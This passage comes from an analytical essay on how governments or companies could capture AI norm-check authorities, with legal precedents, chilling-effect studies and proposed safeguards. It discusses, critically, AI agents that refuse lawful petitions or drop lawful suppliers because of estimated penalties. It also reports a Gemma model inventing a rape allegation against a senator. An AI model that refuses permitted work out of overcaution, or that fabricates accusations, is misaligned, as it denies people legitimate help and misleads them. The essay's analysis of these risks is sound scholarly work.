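SFLC.in replies that Sections 69A and 79 themselves haven't changed since 2015. It adds that an association of 92 Indian news publishers had joined the case, so the court was also hearing from citizens whose speech was at stake. The second point is especially important for norm checks because a provider receives the verdict and has the money to sue, but much of the speech belongs to principals. If courts consider only the provider's rights, a foreign provider may be unable to defend its users.

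X appealed. Thyagarajan reports in *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests* that the company, answering the judge's conclusion that it intended to disregard Indian law, told the court it had received 29,118 government requests to remove posts between January and June 2025 and had complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%. The figures don't show how many requests were justified, because X may have complied with sound requests about fraud or given in to weak ones about politics. They don't measure Sahyog's output either. The Wire, citing court filings that Reuters reviewed, reports far fewer removal orders to X, covering about 1,400 posts or accounts in the 16 months to June 2025, so the two counts must cover different things. X alleges that police forces and the railways ministry used notices against news reports, parody and lawful criticism of officials.

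The appeal has stalled. The Supreme Court halted X's case and three related ones on 22 July 2026, after the government asked it to take them over (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned two of them indefinitely (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The Supreme Court's order did not stop the portal, and X may soon have to join it. In August the company asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction that it do so (LiveLaw, 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*).

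Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier. The 2026 figure is about 18 times the number of addresses that authorities sent to all platforms between March and July. The periods differ and the two figures may count different things, but automated matching of copies could also explain part of the gap. According to Mishra, the government's fact-checking unit has confirmed a direct software link with Meta, set up in 2025 at Meta's request, but rejects reports that blocking is automatic.

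Surya and Usmani also describe a film critic who learned within hours that the IT ministry had asked X to restrict his satirical post. An Instagram user who had criticised a bill on seats for women never learned who, if anyone, had complained about his video. The government says that most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material, and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the material removed after a youth protest in May 2026 was political. Both claims could be true, because a system used mostly against fraud can still be used to suppress political speech in the weeks when that speech is most important.

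A captured norm check would act before publication and apply one instruction to every similar query, whereas Sahyog acts after publication and needs an official to identify each post.

### Informal pressure in American law

A government may not even need to issue a notice. In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to identify books unsuitable for people under 18. The commission couldn't ban books or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done. One wholesaler stopped taking orders for the listed books and recalled copies from shops.

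In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had engaged in unconstitutional censorship by sending a book wholesaler lists of objectionable titles, even though the wholesaler was formally free to ignore them. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The commission is probably the closest American precedent for a state-run classification authority, because it only classified books and left others to act on its opinions. A state therefore couldn't defend a norm check merely by calling its verdicts advice. The Court did leave officials some room to consult distributors about what the law requires.

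The Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they can't coerce companies into punishing its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences.

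These factors would help an authority that an official had threatened, or a provider that an official had told to obey an authority, but they might not help either recover money. In July 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Users have a harder problem, because they must show that the pressure caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they hadn't tied particular removals to particular officials or shown that the same harm was likely to recur. The platforms had their own rules and had been removing similar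 posts before some of the contacts began.

Someone whose agent refuses to draft a petition would face the same difficulty, with more organisations involved. The refusal could come from the model's training, the provider's policy, the authority's honest reading of a norm, or a call from a minister's office. Only the last would violate *Vullo*, but the user couldn't tell from the refusal which of these had caused it.

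#### The withdrawal of Gemma

In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of AI models that anyone can download. A Gemma model had invented an allegation against her when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. Blackburn demanded that Google shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that AI Studio was for developers and that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

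This was probably lawful under *Vullo*, because a single senator doesn't regulate Google, the model's accusation was false and damaging, and Google had its own good reasons to act. Still, Google's response was much broader than the error. People using the website lost access to everything the model could do, most of which had nothing to do with the senator. Blackburn's letter came shortly after a Senate hearing on how officials had pressured technology companies to suppress speech.

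The people who lost access could still download the model and run it themselves. They would have no such fallback if a state-controlled authority stopped answering or changed its verdicts, because the authority exists only as a live service.

### Procurement conditions

A government that buys AI services can attach conditions to the contracts. Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

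The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. They had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply basic documentation, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad outputs. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may also have to pay for removing its model.

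The rules are milder than the order's title suggests. They cover only what the government buys, and vendors can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions and evaluations. A tax office has good reason to want a chatbot that doesn't lecture people about politics. But the neutrality rule's only example of bias is dogma from one political side, so vendors can infer which complaints to expect. A vendor that sells the same model to everyone may also find it cheaper to change the model for all its customers than to maintain a federal version.

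The main constitutional limit is that the government may decide what its money pays for but can't use that money to control what recipients say elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court applied this limit to strike down a rule that required organisations fighting AIDS with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could therefore require its own purchasing agents to consult an authority it trusts, but it couldn't require vendors to connect every other customer's agents too. If a vendor did so voluntarily, to save money or please a large customer, that decision would be much harder to challenge.

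### How shared lists grow

A government can also capture an authority gradually by adding purposes beyond the one people originally accepted. In 2004 the British telecommunications company BT introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block web addresses with child abuse images. Seven years later, film studios asked the High Court to order BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a piracy site. The court agreed, and BT's existing filter made that decision easier.

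Shared hash lists have also spread beyond child abuse images. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, now runs the database, which at first focused on groups under United Nations sanctions. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the forum began sharing hashes of attackers' own footage, and in 2021 it announced plans to include manifestos.

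Each addition to the list had an obvious justification, but each also moved the list further from material that is illegal for anyone to hold. A historian or reporter may need a manifesto that a platform wants to keep from imitators. Members of the forum each decide what to do about a match, so a reporter may still be able to post on one platform what another removes. A compulsory norm check would end that variation between platforms.

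Lists grow partly because most of the cost comes at the start. Once a registry has staff, software and connections to every provider, adding a category costs very little, and its supporters have to justify only that category, not the whole system again. In 2021, Apple planned to scan photographs being uploaded to its cloud service for known abuse images. Critics warned that governments would demand scans for material on other lists. Apple promised to refuse, but it abandoned the plan the following year. Hadfield and colleagues suggest wider registries for lawful material that a community disapproves of, a purpose that would be easy to stretch from the start.

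### Capture by companies

Companies may also want to control an authority. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often control their own regulators, because a favourable rule benefits each company much more than it harms each customer. Providers would have further advantages over a classification authority, since they would pay many of its fees and employ most of the people who understood its software. The Italian football league Serie A donated the Piracy Shield software to the regulator that runs it.

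Private standard-setting shows how a company could do this. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American state and local governments adopt as law. Before its members voted in 1980 on whether to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to this conduct even though the steel makers had followed the association's rules.

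A large supplier could pack a trade association's norm authority in the same way and have it classify a cheaper rival as unacceptable. This wouldn't be state capture, and antitrust law would give the rival a remedy. But an authority that depends on a few providers is easier for a government to capture, because officials can pressure those providers instead of the authority.

### Whether democratic design would prevent capture

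Hadfield and colleagues have two answers to these concerns. The members of a Model Specification Institution would be chosen democratically, and participation could be left open.

Democratic selection protects well against control by a provider, but much less against a government with a large majority. Hungary's parliament, for example, elected the country's Media Council under rules that looked demanding. Random selection of jurors would be harder to manipulate, provided someone outside the government draws the names and trains the program that predicts their verdicts. Open participation can also be manipulated, as when the steel makers brought in enough new members to win a vote.

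The freedom to leave is more valuable, because an authority that nobody has to consult can't suppress much. But a state that wants to capture an authority also has good reason to make it compulsory. X stayed out of Sahyog until an Indian court directed it to join. The state's own agents could remain outside, since Ansari found none of the existing control mechanisms adequate against a state that runs its own models.

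A third answer is that agents could learn to ignore an authority that people don't respect. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, including Hadfield and Trivedi, tested this in a simulated farming village (*Normative Modules*, 2024). A newcomer agent, running on GPT-4 and told to "be a good citizen", joined villagers who could harvest five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should pick. The villagers followed fixed scripts and criticised anyone who broke the norm they actually followed, so the agent had to work out which chieftain, if any, they obeyed.

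The normative module in the title is an addition to the agent that estimates whether the villagers would criticise each possible action and whether a given chieftain would disapprove of it. The software gives each chieftain a weight and adjusts it according to how well that chieftain's announcements predict the villagers' criticism. The agent then chooses actions that it predicts will draw little criticism. Sarkar and colleagues compared this agent with one that lacked the module.

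In one experiment, all the villagers ignored the only chieftain. The agent with the module often obeyed the chieftain by mistake when only one villager was present, but almost entirely stopped doing so when there were five. The ordinary agent kept obeying the chieftain much of the time, even while the villagers criticised it. In the other experiment, several chieftains gave different instructions and the villagers followed one of them. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the ordinary agent often failed to settle on it.

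This is encouraging if an authority loses public support when a state captures it. An agent with such a module could notice that people no longer followed the authority's verdicts and give those verdicts less weight. But Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, with simple scripted villagers. They also acknowledge that they did not examine the incentives behind punishment and obedience in depth.

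The only punishment in the village was criticism from neighbours. A state can add fines, prosecution or the loss of a licence. Suppose n neighbours would each impose a cost c on an agent that obeys a captured authority, while the state detects disobedience with probability d and charges a penalty F. An agent that only wants to avoid punishment ignores the authority when

nc > dF

Suppose five neighbours each impose a penalty of 1 on an agent for obeying the captured authority, for a total of 5. If disobeying carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 10, so the agent obeys. The module could be working perfectly, because it learns whose verdicts predict punishment, and the captured authority's verdicts now predict it.

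If a compliance layer blocks every action that the authority prohibits, an agent can conclude that nobody respects the authority and still be unable to disobey it. The evidence for that conclusion may also disappear. Villagers who fear the state's penalty could stop criticising people who obey, and a newcomer would then see a community that appeared to accept the authority.

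## Chilling effects on people and on the agents that act for them

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful behaviour that nobody has blocked, such as criticising an authority, to avoid punishment, exposure or disapproval. A norm check could chill people who never receive a "prohibited" verdict, because they decide beforehand not to ask their agents for anything that might look bad. Agents could also drop lawful plans themselves if their software calculates that the plans are too risky.

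### Fear of punishment and conformity

Most legal writing on chilling effects follows Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which treated chilling as a kind of deterrence. Courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive, so a newspaper that knows its story is true may still decide not to print it. The US Supreme Court had used the same reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which held that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they had to guarantee every fact. Schauer distinguished chilling from benign deterrence, in which the law discourages only what it forbids.

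Schauer called the theory of chilling effects a "branch of decision theory", since it assumes that people compare what they gain by speaking with the probable penalty. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) argues that people rarely do this. Most people don't know what the law says, and one review that Penney cites found the deterrent effect of criminal punishment to be "modest to negligible". In Penney's account, people who are unsure how to act copy what others do and approve of.

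The psychologist Muzafer Sherif demonstrated this in the 1930s with a point of light in a dark room. The light was still but appeared to move, and Sherif asked people how far it had moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone. In groups of three they converged on a common answer, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone.

If Penney is right, observation can chill people even when no penalty is likely, and it can change what they say as well as how much. *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) also uses social psychology to connect surveillance with conformity. Fear of punishment can also change what people say. Norton (2025) writes in *Fear and Free Speech* that speakers who fear the government often express themselves differently, not only less.

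Both theories are useful for norm checks, because people will probably react much as Penney describes, while an agent that adds up expected penalties would react as Schauer assumed people do.

### What people did after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden about mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Researchers could then compare what people did online before and after the surveillance became public.

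Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards. Two conflicts in Gaza had sent many readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney also analysed the other 47 articles separately. Their views dropped by about 24% in June 2013. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before then, and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

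Part of that drop was unrelated to terrorism, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time. Relative to the whole site, the 47 articles lost about a tenth of their views. Penney also looked at articles that should not worry anybody, and found that views of those on infrastructure, such as bridges, hardly changed. Views of those on security agencies fell by 19% in one version of the analysis and 7% in another, compared with 26% and 25% for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. Neither fall for the security agencies was statistically significant, but 19% is fairly close to 26%.

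The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. If the Hamas article is included, the drop in June 2013 is larger, but the change in the later trend is no longer statistically significant. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism, in which case some fall by June was likely anyway. A sudden drop appears in every version of the analysis, so there was probably some chilling, but its size and duration are uncertain.

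Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries and independent ratings of each term's sensitivity. According to Penney, they found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. In a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker listed reasons to expect no change, including that the disclosures about NSA surveillance might not interest many people.

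Surveys suggest that most people carried on as before. About a quarter of Americans who knew of the surveillance told the Pew Research Center that they had changed how they used technology. In Germany, mistrust of government and corporate data processing rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority of internet users reported managing their personal data differently. Penney also cites researchers who expect any chilling to fade as people get used to surveillance.

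Other studies asked people what they would do. In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors online activity. She then showed participants an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked how willing they were to respond to it. Among those who accepted the monitoring as necessary, the reminder reduced willingness to express views they thought were unpopular. This fits Penney's theory better than Schauer's, because commenting on foreign policy is legal and few people would expect a penalty for it.

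In a survey of responses to imagined situations that Penney published in 2017, a new law on online speech chilled people least, monitoring by the government or an internet company chilled them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally chilled them most. Penney concludes that chilling grows as the threat becomes more personal. But a personal threat also makes a penalty much more likely, so Schauer would also have expected it to have the largest effect. The finding that monitoring chilled people more than the law did is better evidence for conformity.

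### Why courts often doubt the harm

Schauer admitted in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". American courts often want more than a plaintiff's word that they were chilled. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists sued over an Army programme that kept files on political protesters. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4, holding that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm. According to the Free Speech Center, the majority also thought the plaintiffs were obviously not chilled, since they had identified themselves by suing. This reasoning makes such cases almost impossible to win, because people too frightened to speak are unlikely to sue.

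In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists said they were avoiding confidential conversations with people abroad because the government might be listening. They lost because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their calls or was about to, and the government keeps that information secret.

*Chill*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that the Court has been badly inconsistent. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it let a political group challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements because the threat of prosecution was credible, even though nobody was prosecuting the group at the time. American courts therefore take fear of a penalty more seriously than the effects of being watched, although Penney's survey suggests that monitoring chills people more than a new law does. Someone who has quietly stopped asking an agent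 for help with petitions would have no verdict or penalty to show a judge.

### Queries that reveal intentions

A query to a classification authority can reveal much more about what a person will do than a search for "rent strike" can. If a tenant's agent asks whether it may invite 40 neighbours to withhold their rent, the log records the plan and may identify its organiser, and that record remains even if the tenant drops the plan an hour later.

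People who know that their agents' compliance queries are logged may ask their agents to do less. The Wikipedia and Google studies make this plausible, but they measured reading and searching, so extending their findings to delegated tasks is an inference. The effect could be stronger with agents because a query is more personal than a page view. It could also be weaker because the compliance layer sends its queries out of sight, and people won't hold back because of a log they don't know about. Wikipedia's readers, by contrast, were reacting to surveillance that was front-page news around the world.

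An audit of verdicts would miss this kind of loss. Suppose 1,000 people a month want an agent's help with a lawful leaflet about a rent strike, and the authority wrongly prohibits 5% of the requests. It blocks 50 people, and 950 get their leaflets. If a tenth of the 1,000 then stop asking, which is about the size of the fall on Wikipedia relative to the whole site, the authority blocks 45 of the remaining 900, and 855 get their leaflets. More than twice as many people gave up as were blocked, yet the false-block rate is still 5%. Some of the 100 who gave up will write the leaflet themselves and lose only some time.

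If a state made the queries compulsory, people would have a better legal argument than the plaintiffs in *Laird* had. California used to require charities to give its attorney general a form naming their larger donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement 6–3, although the charities already gave the same form to the federal tax authorities and California treated it as confidential. The majority held that disclosure to the government alone can deter people from associating with each other. The dissenting justices objected that the majority had not required proof that anyone was deterred. *Bonta* would be much less useful against a private authority that principals chose to consult, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

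### Agents that calculate the risk of punishment

People may not calculate penalties, but an agent can, and Hadfield and colleagues want agents to do so. In their formal model, an agent's reward includes the sanctions it expects as well as its material gains. In simplified form, an action is worth

m − qF

where m is the money the action earns, q is the agent's estimate of the chance of punishment, and F is the size of the penalty.

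Suppose a supplier who has criticised a local official charges the retailer $200 less than any rival does. The agent estimates a 3% chance that keeping this supplier will lead to a $10,000 penalty, such as the loss of a permit. The expected penalty of $300 is more than the $200 saving, so the agent drops the supplier. The supplier has broken no law, no authority has returned a verdict, and nobody at the retailer has decided to give in to the official.

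An official could get this result with little effort. If 100 retailers run similar agents, the ability to punish three of them could be enough to make all 100 drop the supplier, and the official would then have no need to punish anyone.

A threat takes even less effort. Suppose the agent's 3% estimate assumes that one official in ten sometimes retaliates, and that those who do punish 30% of the time. Suppose also that these officials are nine times as likely as the others to send a threat. After one threat, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance that this official is one of them from 10% to 50%. The chance of punishment then rises to 15% and the expected penalty to $1,500, even if the official was bluffing.

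Mistaken estimates can also last a long time. If the true chance of punishment is 1%, the expected penalty is only $100 and the retailer should keep the supplier. But an agent that drops the supplier never learns whether the retailer would have been punished, so it gets no evidence that its estimate was too high. If many retailers run agents on the same model, all of them could make the same mistake.

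The two measures that Hadfield and colleagues propose for judging agents would not reliably detect the problem. "Sanction regret" counts the punishable actions an agent takes beyond those expected in a community that follows its norms. An agent that drops every controversial supplier could score perfectly, as long as dropping them is not itself punishable. "Normative competence" compares an agent's results with those of an agent that knows exactly how the community labels and punishes behaviour. But if the official does punish 3% of the time, the fully informed agent will drop the supplier too, because the formula treats lawful and unlawful punishments the same way.

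Hadfield and colleagues clearly don't want this outcome, since they consider private employers' resistance to unlawful government demands important for protecting democracy. An opposing norm could change the agent's decision. Suppose the retailers' trade association fines members $4,000 for dropping suppliers over politics and catches 5% of those who do. Dropping the supplier would then cost an expected $200 and keeping it a net $100, so the agent would keep it. After the official's threat, however, keeping the supplier would cost a net $1,300, and the association's fine would be far too small to change the agent's decision.

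These conclusions follow from the model's arithmetic, and applying them to commercial agents is an inference. In the simulated farming village, agents with a normative module avoided criticism, but no official threatened them. A provider could tell its agents to ignore unlawful threats. The retailer would then risk losing its permit, and some retailers would prefer an agent that gave in.

### Refusals that spread

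Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to take part in third-party punishment, in which people who were not harmed by a violation still penalise the violator. For example, an agent might refuse to buy from a company that ignores court orders. Human buyers already do this to some extent, and companies would have less reason to behave well if agents replaced those buyers and dealt with anyone. This is a good argument when the company has ignored a court order, but if the accusation is wrong, a single mistake leads many agents to refuse to buy from the company.

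Suppose a supplier sells to 50 retailers. If each retailer's agent judges the supplier independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to deal with it, the supplier loses 2.5 retailers on average and almost certainly keeps most of its customers. If all 50 agents rely on one authority with the same 5% error rate, the average loss is still 2.5 retailers, but the supplier has a 5% chance of losing all 50 at once.

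Shared refusals also make speaking more expensive. Suppose a supplier that criticises an official has a 1% chance of being labelled a violator by the authority, and would lose $10,000 a year from each retailer that acts on the label. If one retailer acts on it, the supplier's expected loss is $100 a year. If all 50 do, it is $5,000, and the criticism probably earns the supplier nothing. Suppliers who see this happen to a competitor may keep quiet even if they never receive a verdict themselves.

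An agent that believes the label is wrong may still have to respect it. Hadfield and colleagues discuss theories in which a community also punishes those who fail to punish violators. If dealing with the supplier could cost the agent $10,000 of business in this way, a 3% risk of that loss would again outweigh a $200 saving.

Shared refusals have been very damaging in the past. In November 1947, Hollywood's studios announced that they would not employ ten film-makers who had refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about communism. The blacklist later grew to hundreds of people.

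The Supreme Court has also accepted that an official label can make people avoid the thing it labels. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California politician wanted to show three foreign films that the Justice Department had classified as "political propaganda". The Court let him sue because showing them under that label could damage his reputation and his chances of re-election. It then upheld the label, partly because the law didn't stop anyone from showing the films.

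Agents would presumably make such refusals worse, because software can check a label before every purchase, whereas human buyers forget to check, disagree with the label, or badly need the part.

### Clear verdicts and intended deterrence

Norm checks might also reduce chilling because, under both theories, much of it comes from uncertainty. Penney expects clearer and narrower laws to help, along with more openness about how organisations use data. Someone unsure whether a leaflet was lawful could find out in a second and then print it. If an "allowed" verdict reduced the retailer's estimated risk from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty would fall to $50 and the agent would keep the supplier.

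A norm check can reduce chilling effects only if its verdict restrains whoever does the punishing. A trade association's verdict can't stop an official from withholding a permit. A verdict on one leaflet also doesn't settle what the next one may contain, and each new query adds to the log of queries. Clear verdicts don't help when the rule itself suppresses speech, as with a plainly worded ban on criticising the mayor.

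A better argument for norm checks is that some would protect speakers. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Citron and Penney (2019) describe how online abuse drives women and marginalised groups away from the internet, and argue that a legal response could prevent this. Norton similarly describes people who speak less because they fear a speaker will physically harm them. A check that stopped agents from sending threats could therefore free more speech than it chilled, although a broad definition of "threat" would reduce that benefit.

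The law intends some deterrence, such as when an agent refuses to buy goods made with forced labour because the retailer could be fined. Stoycheff and three colleagues found in 2019 that awareness of government surveillance reduced people's intentions to break the law.

But heavier penalties deter both lawful and unlawful conduct. Suppose an unlawful purchase has a 30% chance of a $10,000 penalty, and a lawful one has a 3% chance of the same penalty by mistake. Agents will give up unlawful purchases worth less than $3,000 to them and lawful ones worth less than $300. Raising the penalty to $50,000 increases those limits to $15,000 and $1,500. Keeping the penalty at $10,000 and halving the rate of mistaken punishment would reduce the limit for lawful purchases to $150 without changing the limit for unlawful ones, provided the agents learned of the change.

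## Safeguards and the failures each one prevents

Reducing mistaken penalties and verdicts would reduce the chilling effect on lawful behaviour. But a wrong "prohibited" verdict may come from an honest error, a cautious provider or a minister's order, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others. An appeal can correct an honest error, but it is much less useful against a minister's order when the minister also appoints the people who hear appeals.

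### Making the censor go to court

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's State Board of Censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him for not submitting it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The ruling left film censorship legal but changed the procedures censors had to follow.

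Under Maryland's law, an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to persuade a court that the Constitution protected the film, and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but the Supreme Court cited only three, and exhibitors probably appealed when they expected to win. Justice Brennan recognised that many would never appeal, because showing one film in one city may not be worth a long lawsuit. A provider that earns 10 cents from a petition has even less reason to sue.

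The Court set three conditions for a film censor:

1. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or ask a court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest workable time.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. The law required a hearing one day after both sides had stated their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing.

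Applied to a norm check, these conditions could mean that a "prohibited" verdict on an expressive act lapses after 48 hours unless the authority asks a judge to uphold it. This would protect people who can't afford to challenge a wrong verdict. It would also be expensive, because an authority that prohibited 2% of a million petition drafts a year would have to file 20,000 cases to keep every verdict in force. The authority would probably bring a few test cases about the rule itself and let the other petitions through, including some unlawful ones. Even a 48-hour limit would be too long for someone who has to deliver a petition the same day.

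The conditions made film censorship too burdensome for most states. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia article *Freedman v. Maryland* reports that all but one of the remaining censoring states stopped within two years. Maryland rewrote its law to comply and continued censoring films until 1981. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Chicago's ordinance in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) because it allowed 50 to 57 days for administrative review and did not guarantee a prompt court decision.

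A government could also argue that the conditions don't apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city need not meet them when it issues permits for large park events without regard to what people will say there. A ministry that required permits for petitions would probably call its rule neutral too, although petitions, unlike large events, don't take up park space.

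The *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability* (2015), drawn up by civil society groups from several countries, go further than *Freedman*. Under them, nobody should have to restrict content until an independent and impartial court has found it unlawful. The court's order must identify the material, document its legal basis and, where relevant, state how long the restriction lasts. An intermediary should not be liable for ignoring an order that lacks these elements. The intermediary and the user should both have a chance to be heard before the content is restricted. In exceptional circumstances the hearing can come afterward, but a review must then follow as soon as practicable.

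Under these principles, a ministry's "prohibited" would be only advice. That would prevent an official from turning an opinion about the law into a binding verdict, but it would also slow action against fraud. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2015) calls the court-order rule an "extreme position" against the growing number of administrative schemes. European law is less strict. Recital 25 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, accepts removal orders from administrative authorities as well as courts. A reasonable compromise would let an administrative order bind for a day or two and then lapse unless a court confirmed it.

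### Reasons and appeals

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a hosting service to explain its restrictions to the affected user. By the time a restriction takes effect, the service must tell the user what facts it relied on, which law or contract term it applied, whether software was involved, and how to seek redress.

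This would help a supplier or petitioner who now gets only an unexplained refusal. But the article covers only restrictions on material that a user has supplied, so an agent's refusal to draft something probably falls outside it. It also exempts government orders, which are covered by Article 9. That article requires the order to give reasons and the service to pass them on.

A government can avoid the rules on orders by getting its wishes into a company's terms of service. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms enforced their own terms in 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion warned that governments could influence moderation by supplying standards that companies build into their AI tools. Under the Manila Principles,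 governments should not use such pressure, but the principles aren't law.

Platforms must also send their reasons to a public database, but the submissions are of poor quality. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, and found problems at all eight. X's median delay in submitting its statements was 30.9 days. YouTube's own report counted about 30 million actions against users' content under its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual even though it had made them almost instantly.

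The database also leaves out the removed content, so an outsider can't judge whether a removal was justified. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European elections and saw no meaningful change in how platforms moderated. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database had hidden the changes. A norm check that published only totals and broad categories could also hide a new political rule.

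Appeals have corrected many decisions that would otherwise have stood. The European Commission reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The 30% doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions, because people appeal the ones they think are wrong.

If the platform stands by its decision, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified dispute body for free or for a nominal fee. In Prighter's text of the article, the platform pays the body's fees if it loses, the body can't impose a binding settlement, and the user can still go to court. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and issued about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency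 Report* (2026).

| Appeals Centre Europe's decisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. But it could review the content in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. A default decision is formally a win for the user, but the platform is free to ignore it.

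Platforms vary widely in whether they act on dispute bodies' decisions. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. The final outcome matched the body's ruling in nearly 90% of TikTok's cases and about 13% of Meta's. Both figures include cases where the body agreed with the platform.

The agent could prevent missing evidence by keeping the norm-check query and the signed verdict and giving both to the reviewer. The law could then make a "prohibited" verdict lapse if the authority didn't defend it within a set time. The delay is harder to fix. An average of 65 days may be acceptable for a photograph, but a petition often has a deadline.

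### Limits on the authority's power

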